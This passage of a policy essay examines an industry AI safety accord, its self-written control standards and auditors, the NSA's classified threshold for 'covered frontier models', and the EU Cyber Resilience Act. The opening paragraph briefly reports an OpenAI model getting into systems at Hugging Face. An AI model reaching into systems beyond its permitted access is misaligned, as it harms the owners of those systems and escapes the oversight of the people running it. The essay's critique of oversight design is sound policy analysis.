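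The companies agreed that by the end of December they would form the teams, hire the auditors and announce a timetable for the controls. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* quotes the White House as saying that the companies also committed to having "minimum internal standards" for the controls by 31 January 2027. One purpose of the controls is to stop models from getting into other people's systems, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face.

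The companies will write these standards themselves. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that under the Accord they are to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. The government neither appoints a common auditor nor prescribes a testing method. The word "internal" suggests that each company may end up with its own minimum. If so, one company could require a human to approve every connection an agent makes during a test while another only kept a log, and both could pass their audits.

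The published commitments provide no period for public comment on the standards. The government's new Super Intelligence Force, which oversees the Accord, is supposed to consult consumers, public interest groups and others for a report on AI's risks and opportunities. That report is due 120 days after the force was announced on 4 October. The deadline would be 1 February 2027, the day after the standards are due. Outsiders may therefore influence what the government thinks of the standards, but probably not what the first version requires.

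Outside auditors could partly compensate for this. But Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that they have no deadline for finishing. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who audits the AI auditors. Desai's firm sells AI assessments and might gain from stricter rules about who can provide them, but the question is a good one when companies choose their own auditors. The auditors report to each company's board committee, so outsiders can inspect the results only if the companies publish them.

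The Accord now adds almost nothing to any of the five powers, but it could add a good deal with little effort. The companies could publish their draft standards, accept comments for a month and explain which ones they rejected, as public agencies often do. They could also let NIST combine the six drafts into one text that auditors would apply to every company.

### When the state has interests of its own

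Government involvement is less attractive if the government wants something other than security for everyone. Intelligence agencies protect their own country's systems and break into other countries', so they have reason to fix some flaws and keep others secret. The NSA, for example, helped write the public standard that included Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator in which it is widely believed to have placed a backdoor.

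An executive order from June 2026 gives the NSA an even more direct role in AI. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) explains that agencies led by the NSA must develop a classified process for measuring how well models can hack, and set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director, rather than a civilian body such as NIST, makes the final determination. The government then asks companies to share their strongest models with it up to 30 days before release.

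Some of this secrecy is defensible, because test questions lose their value once developers can train on them, and a detailed hacking test might help attackers. The NSA also knows more about hacking than most civilian agencies. But outsiders can't tell whether a classified threshold is sensible, or whether officials apply it equally to companies they like and dislike. Before the signing, Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Engadget that an opaque process could let a government block a model for political reasons (*Trump signs scaled-back AI cybersecurity order*).

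The order calls the review voluntary. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank that often opposes the administration, argues that the president now runs the equivalent of a licensing regime, in near-total secrecy and without explicit authority from Congress. Whether this criticism is fair depends on what happens to a company that refuses the review. The export restriction in June 2026, after which Anthropic switched off two models worldwide, gave companies reason to think that refusing could hurt their business.

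European governments have conflicts of interest too. The Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to send government response teams an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw, often before a fix exists. While the law was being drafted, dozens of security experts warned that intelligence services might use these reports or that hackers might steal them. But the law also lets response teams tell the public about a severe incident, or make the manufacturer do so, when disclosure is in the public interest. SAFE's government observers would have no such power. A clinic is probably better off with an authority that can warn the public, even if it might misuse reports, than with an exchange whose members can all agree to keep quiet.

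The danger depends largely on whether outsiders can check what the state has done. A German company that distrusts the British government can read Inspect's code and fork it. A developer who suspects that the Sovereign Tech Agency's money has slanted a standard can read the IETF's public discussions. Only a small group with security clearance can check the NSA's threshold. The US government could keep the test questions secret but publish the threshold, the general method and the number of models that crossed it. NIST could also apply the rule it adopted for cryptography after Dual_EC to its agent standards, and acknowledge whatever the NSA contributes to them.
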